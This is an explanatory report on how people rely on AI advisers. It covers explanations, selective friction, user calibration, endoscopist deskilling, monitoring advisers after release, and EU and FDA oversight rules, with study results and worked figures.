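A forcing step makes users work harder without giving them any new information. Making advice easier to check reduces the work instead. Suppose a mistake takes an hour to repair and a check always finds it. If a check takes five minutes, it is worth making only when the advice has more than a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong. If it takes one minute, the threshold falls to 1 in 60, so checking remains worthwhile with a much more accurate adviser. Quicker checks should help most when users are short of time or mental capacity, which Ibrahim and colleagues give as a reason people accept output without verifying it.

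An explanation can make an answer easier to check if following it takes less work than solving the problem again, but an explanation that merely sounds reasonable gives the user nothing to check.

Sources can work in the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found less over-reliance when a chatbot's answers listed sources. The answers didn't explain how the sources supported them, so users had to find the relevant passage themselves. Quoting the passage beside the claim would let users check it faster. Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question, although better AI systems may also have written better explanations.

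Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of support on two reasoning tests. In one, 100 students looked for the missing panel in a grid of abstract shapes. In the other, 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. The researchers chose questions so that the AI got six out of ten right.

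| Task and support | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, AI explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| Shapes, probabilities | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| Logic, answer only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Logic, AI explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |
| Logic, expert explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |

On the logic questions, the AI's explanations helped students accept more right advice and correct more wrong advice. The explanations worked better than forcing and raised students' accuracy well above the AI's own 60% accuracy. A written argument lets the reader test each step against the question. On the shapes, students without AI were right 25% of the time. Any advice helped greatly, but no kind of support did significantly better than another.

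In a separate experiment with the shapes, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Seeing the explanation raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 49%.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit logic better than pictures do. That is plausible, but the two tests also used different AI models, and only 20 students received each kind of support. The safest conclusion is that developers need to test an explanation on the actual task, counting results for right and wrong advice separately. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

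### Adding friction only where it is likely to help

If forcing helps with wrong advice and hurts with right advice, the designer should use it where the advice is most likely to be wrong. The adviser in the section on reliance states 95% confidence in 875 of 1,000 answers and 55% in the other 125, and is right at those rates. The 125 lower-confidence answers contain 56 of its 100 errors. Forcing a 30-second pause on only those answers would take about an hour in total, compared with more than eight hours for all 1,000.

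Suppose forcing had the same effects as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. On the doubtful answers, accuracy would change by:

0.45 × 19 − 0.55 × 5 ≈ +6 points

On the confident answers, it would change by:

0.05 × 19 − 0.95 × 5 ≈ −4 points

Using forcing on every answer would therefore lose about 26 right decisions per 1,000, while using it only on the doubtful ones would gain about 7. These figures depend on effects measured with a different adviser, but the direction would be the same for any adviser whose confidence separates right from wrong answers well enough.

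A warning alone may not be enough. One of the ordinary designs Buçinca and colleagues tested displayed the AI's confidence only when the AI was unsure, and people did no better with it than with a plain explanation. The message gave them a reason to think harder but didn't require them to.

Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of a stricter rule on the shapes task. The rule accepted the AI's answer automatically when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the students' actual 60.5%. All of the gain came from accepting 95% of the right advice instead of 76%, since the rule would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than the students did (31% against 38%). Nobody has used the rule in that experiment, and students who knew about it might have behaved differently.

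Selective friction fails when the adviser is confidently wrong. GPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the logic questions, so a rule based on those probabilities would have left many errors unchecked. In the quiz matches, choosing the more confident side when people and AI disagreed was little better than chance. Before deciding where to add friction, a developer should therefore measure how well the adviser's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on the cases users will bring.

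Friction can also make users less likely to dismiss good advice. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers rejected many sound warnings. Software could let users dismiss minor warnings with one click, but ask for a short reason before they override a serious, high-confidence one. It could also show the finding that triggered the warning, such as a drug dose outside the normal range, so that the officer can check it in seconds. Asking for reasons too often would bring back alert fatigue, so this approach would work best with few serious warnings.

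### Withholding the advice

A designer can also show advice only when the user asks for it. Users who know the answer can then skip the advice and avoid being misled, but the others have to ask for help. In Colombatto and colleagues' first experiment, people requested advice for 81% of events. They asked more often when they had less confidence in themselves or more in the AI. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, by contrast, many participants hardly ever asked.

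Alternatively, the adviser can provide information without a recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues that this makes people weigh the options themselves, but that the information usually supports only the machine's preferred answer. Miller therefore proposes "evaluative AI", which gives the evidence for and against each option. A doctor would see which findings favour pneumonia and which count against it, and the same for each alternative diagnosis.

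According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people with a high need for cognition benefit more from explanations without recommendations, as they do from forcing. But when the adviser is much more accurate than its users, withholding the recommendation removes the most useful thing it has to offer and leaves users to combine the evidence themselves, which they do less accurately. Withholding recommendations makes more sense in training, or when the choice depends on the user's values.

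Users can also decide when to switch an AI off. In another part of the quiz matches, the AI teammates could answer on the team's behalf, and a wrong answer could cost points. Teams could mute an AI that kept making mistakes. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AIs on, but 73% of muting decisions came after the best moment. Seeing the result of each answer helped the teams, but many users of AI advisers don't get this feedback.

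### Helping users know their own ability

Users need to know how good their own judgments are to ask for advice at the right time or override it in the right cases. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured how much this matters. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each was to be over 21, without ever telling them the right answers. Of the participants, 493 saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and the rest worked alone.

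The photographs without AI gave two measures of each participant. Ability was the share of photographs they classified correctly. Calibration was how closely their average confidence matched that share:

calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|

A score of zero is perfect. Almost 80% of participants were overconfident when they worked alone, and on average their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

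The AI's estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from a base of 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points. By the study's estimates, someone whose ability was one standard deviation below average would gain about 9.7 points if they knew their ability was low, but about 7.0 if their calibration was also one standard deviation below average. Overconfident people lost more when the AI was right, and underconfident people lost more when it was wrong.

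The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, yet 68% of those who had its help did worse than they would have by copying its answers. Participants knew only that the AI was better than the average person and worse than the best. They each had to guess whether they were more accurate than the AI, and most overestimated themselves.

People weren't randomly assigned to be well calibrated, so something else about them could explain part of the difference. Caplin and colleagues found almost the same result after adjusting for scores on an intelligence test. Calibration also made no difference for people who never saw the AI, as we would expect if calibration helps people use advice rather than judge faces.

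They also simulated what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated. The AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker participants by 34%, and perfect calibration would have narrowed it by 61%. Weaker participants tended to be worse calibrated, so they had the most to gain.

Caplin and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether training can produce these gains. They cite earlier experiments in which training improved people's calibration, sometimes in under an hour. But in one of these, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) found that feedback reduced the bias in people's confidence without making it better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Such training might persuade a doctor to defer more often without showing the doctor which cases to defer on.

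Researchers could test this directly by training a randomly chosen group of users, giving everyone the same adviser, and comparing their final decisions. Outcome feedback is an obvious way to train them, and Berger and colleagues' re-analysis tentatively supports it. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, feedback combined with payment for accuracy helped people reject wrong advice, but the experiment didn't measure whether they had learned about themselves or about the chatbot.

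In the meantime, an organisation could tell users how accurate they are. If someone is right about 65% of the time, it takes roughly 90 cases with known answers to estimate their accuracy to within 10 percentage points. A radiologist could read that many old scans in a few sessions, then see their own accuracy next to the adviser's.

### Giving users a weaker adviser

A more radical idea is to give users a less accurate adviser so that they stay attentive. Dell'Acqua's work on recruiters provides the best argument for this. In the model, a better adviser can lead users to check so much less that final accuracy falls. In the experiment, recruiters spent longer on each application when their AI was less accurate. Users who keep checking may also keep the skills they need when the adviser fails.

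The objection is that a less accurate adviser will certainly make more errors, while its users may not become more vigilant, or may not catch the extra errors even if they do. Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time and its user catches one error in five, which leaves 4 mistakes in 100 decisions. With an adviser that is right 85% of the time, the user would have to catch 11 of its 15 errors (73%) to do equally well, without rejecting any more of its right answers. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, students corrected only 48% of errors even with the best explanations.

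Dell'Acqua's results with recruiters don't overcome this objection. Recruiters with the weaker AI were not clearly more accurate than those with the stronger one, and both groups would have done better by always following the stronger AI. Caplin and colleagues' participants already overrode an adviser more accurate than they were too often, and a weaker adviser would have given them more reason to override it.

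The proposal to make an adviser less accurate so that users stay alert is most plausible when users can check its answers almost perfectly, as a programmer with thorough tests can, but in that case the organisation can require the check and keep the more accurate adviser. In medicine, the proposal would also mean giving some patients bad advice to keep their doctors alert, which would be hard to justify to those patients.

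An organisation could try to keep users attentive by occasionally adding test cases with wrong advice, and correcting any wrong answer before anyone acts on it. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into baggage scans. The test cases would have to be rare, and users would need to know about them. Otherwise users might think the adviser is worse than it is and start rejecting its good advice.

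## Monitoring the adviser and its users after release

Most of the experiments described so far took each participant a few hours at most. Over months of daily use, people may lose skills they no longer practise, and an adviser that was well calibrated at release may become less so as the cases change. A single user can rarely notice either problem, so the organisation has to look for them.

### Losing the skill to take over

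The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of lost skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who must also step in when the machine fails. But the operator no longer does the everyday work that maintained the skills needed to do so. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, because they must be ready to intervene in rare but crucial cases.

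An adviser can weaken its users' own skills. A doctor who reads every scan with the adviser's answer already on the screen gets little practice at finding tumours unprompted, and will need that skill when the adviser misses one.

Some loss of skill may be worth accepting. Suppose an adviser raises detection by 6 percentage points when it is on, and regular use lowers detection by 6 points when the adviser is off. If it is on for 95% of cases, detection still rises by 5.4 points on average. The loss is more serious if it also makes users worse at catching the adviser's errors, because that lowers accuracy when the adviser is on.

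### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen.

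The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare examinations from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with examinations from AI-off days in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period.

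If the AI caused this drop, some trials have overstated its benefits. In the second period, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI. This rate was 3 percentage points higher than without it in the same period, but 3 points lower than before the AI was introduced. A trial that began after the AI's introduction would have reported only the gain.

But other things changed at the same time, and the study had no comparison centres without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload may have caused the drop. The mix of patients may also have changed in ways the researchers couldn't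 adjust for, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Either explanation would also fit the lower detection rate on AI days than in the earlier period, although that difference could be chance.

By a rough calculation, the five women among the endoscopists account for about two-thirds of the drop. Their detection rate fell from 37.5%, much higher than the men's, to 22.4%, which was then the same as the men's. A very high rate over three months is often partly luck, so some of that fall would probably have happened anyway.

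Even if the AI was responsible, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The endoscopists averaged 28 years' experience and still did almost half of their examinations without AI. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to having help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The clinicians in the GPT-5 kidney trial, who did worse than the control group before they saw any advice, may also have taken less care because they expected help.

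### Later studies of endoscopists

If the problem is reduced effort, performance should recover once the AI is gone. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

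| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced group. Adjusted for differences between patients, that group's performance was about the same after the AI was removed as before it was introduced.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced group, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 2. The inexperienced group gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss. The Norwegian study also tested endoscopists after they had stopped using AI, whereas those in the Polish study worked without it on some days while still using it on others. Both results could be right if doctors try less hard while AI is part of their routine and recover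 once they stop using it.

Two other studies also found no harm. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline over three years, although doctors might have improved over that time anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it included only six endoscopists.

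A temporary drop in unaided performance is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown a lasting loss of skill in endoscopists. To settle the question, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and regularly test both groups without it.

### When everyone follows the same adviser

A second opinion protects a patient only if the second doctor might notice what the first one missed. If two doctors working alone each miss a certain cancer in 10% of the patients who have it, and do so independently, both will miss it in 1% of these patients. If both always follow the same adviser, which misses the cancer in 5%, each doctor misses half as many cancers as before. But they miss the same ones, so the second opinion no longer helps and both miss the cancer in 5% of these patients instead of 1%.

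| First doctor | Second doctor | Cancers missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Unaided | 1% |
| Follows the adviser | Follows the same adviser | 5% |
| Follows the adviser | Unaided | 0.5% |

Patients who see two doctors do best if only one doctor uses the adviser, provided that the adviser's misses are independent of the unaided doctor's. Giving the second doctor a different adviser could reduce misses further, but two advisers built on the same language model or trained on similar data would probably share many errors.

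Shared errors are also harder to discover. When two doctors disagree, someone has a reason to investigate, but doctors who follow the same adviser will rarely disagree. The harm is also less predictable. If 100 clinics each see one patient with a rare disease, independent doctors who miss it 10% of the time will miss about ten cases. If all the clinics follow one adviser that doesn't recognise the disease, they may miss all 100.

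### What one user can notice

If an adviser is wrong in 2% of cases, a user has a 36% chance of encountering no errors in 50 cases, and may not recognise the errors that do occur.

Suppose an update doubles the adviser's error rate from 2% to 4%. Even a user who learns every outcome has a 23% chance of seeing two errors or fewer in the next 100 cases, no more than the old version's average. If 50 such users pooled their results, they would find about 200 errors instead of the old version's 100, and the problem would be obvious. The organisation therefore needs to collect results from all its users.

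### Checking the adviser on recent cases

For example, a hospital group whose 50 doctors each handle 400 cases a month with an adviser's help should draw a random sample of recent cases each month, establish the right answers and check whether the adviser was right as often as its stated confidence implied. The sample needs to be as large as for a calibration test before release, and it must include cases in which nobody questioned the advice.

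While waiting for outcomes that take months to appear, the group can watch for changes in the patients' ages, the scanners in use or how often the adviser states high confidence. Any of these changes is a reason to check the adviser's accuracy sooner, although it may not have fallen. Even a well-calibrated adviser will fail some monthly tests by chance, so the group should confirm a bad result on new cases before acting on it.

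When the developer releases an update, the group should first run the new version on recent cases without showing the doctors its answers. An update can raise average accuracy and still introduce errors that the doctors haven't learned to expect.

### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

The group should also record every override and find out who was right, as the test of the human veto requires. The number of overrides alone can be misleading. Suppose doctors override 100 of 1,000 recommendations in January and 40 in June. The table shows January and three possible explanations for the June figure.

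| Situation | Adviser's errors | Overrides | Right overrides | Adviser's errors caught | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 100 | 60 | 75% | 60 |
| June, adviser has improved | 40 | 40 | 30 | 75% | 20 |
| June, doctors choose better | 80 | 40 | 38 | 48% | 44 |
| June, doctors pay less attention | 80 | 40 | 24 | 30% | 72 |

The override rate in June is the same in all three scenarios. If the adviser has improved, or the doctors have learned when to override it, their greater trust is justified and they make fewer final errors than in January. If the doctors have stopped paying attention, they make more final errors than in January.

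The group can't detect the inattention from the accuracy of the overrides either, because inattentive doctors are still right in 60% of their overrides, as in January. It has to check cases in which doctors accepted the advice. In January, the advice was wrong in 20 of the 900 accepted cases (2.2%). With inattentive doctors, it is wrong in 56 of 960 (5.8%). A random sample of about 180 accepted cases would usually be enough to detect a rise that large.

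### Testing users with known answers

Mixing in test cases where the answer is known and the advice is wrong measures attention more directly. Giving each doctor two a month would produce 100 results a month for the group, enough to estimate the share of errors its doctors catch to within about 10 points. The test cases would raise the error rate doctors see only from 2% to 2.5%. Measuring one doctor as precisely would take over four years, so the results are better for judging the whole system than for ranking individuals.

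The adviser's own past errors make good test cases, because invented errors may be unusually easy or hard to spot. The group should choose errors that a specialist could recognise from the information on the screen, since accepting an error that nobody could have recognised isn't a sign of inattention. The group should also include some cases in which the advice is right but doctors have tended to reject it, so that the test can detect under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

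Finally, doctors should sometimes work without the adviser, both to practise and to have their skill measured. Switching the adviser on and off automatically, as in the Polish trial, stops them from choosing the easiest cases for these sessions. If the adviser is much more accurate than the doctors, withholding it from real patients is hard to justify, so the group should use old cases with known outcomes.

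The group also needs to measure unaided performance before it introduces the adviser, or it will have nothing to compare later results with. This comparison can require many cases. For example, to reliably detect a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers would need about 820 examinations from before the adviser was introduced and 820 from after, somewhat more than Budzyń and colleagues had.

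### European rules on oversight

Many AI advisers used in hiring, lending and medicine count as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to stay alert to automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on.

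These requirements don't apply yet. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI covered by existing product safety laws, including many medical devices, it postponed them to August 2, 2028.

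Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. The same regulation also weakened a duty already in force. Organisations now only have to take measures that support their staff's learning about AI, instead of ensuring that staff understand it well enough.

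*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In experiments by Li and colleagues, warning people about an overconfident adviser hardly improved their decisions, which is another reason to doubt the requirement.

Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, so a provider might try to comply by adding warnings that make users reject good advice. Measurements of how many errors users catch and how much good advice they reject would be better evidence of effective oversight. The Commission could recommend such measurements in its planned guidelines on this part of the Act.

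### American guidance on clinical advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) explains which advisers count as devices. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, is the FDA's nonbinding interpretation of the law.

An adviser is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it makes recommendations to health professionals, not patients, and works from medical information such as symptoms and test results. It must also let professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the adviser. The exemption wouldn't cover the ear model, because software that analyses medical images is regulated as a device even if it explains its answers clearly.

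In its guidance, the FDA warns that automation bias can lead professionals to follow wrong advice, or to miss something because the software didn't prompt them. It doesn't accept that professionals can independently review advice in critical, time-sensitive decisions, because people under time pressure can't properly consider other information. For other decisions, it recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the adviser, and that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data.

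The requirement for independent review fits poorly with an adviser that is much more accurate than its users. A doctor who reads the explanation and then trusts their own judgement may make a worse decision, as many clinicians did in the kidney trial. The requirement comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, so the FDA can't drop it. If doctors ought to rely heavily on an adviser, its developer would do better to seek authorisation for it as a device, with evidence that it is accurate enough.

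On August 18, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the discussion paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

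On that scale, an adviser that leaves the decision to a doctor would appear less risky than a system that acts alone. But if the doctor accepts almost all of its advice, including most of its errors, the adviser is in practice making the decisions. Regulators could use results from cases with known answers to judge how independently the adviser really acts.
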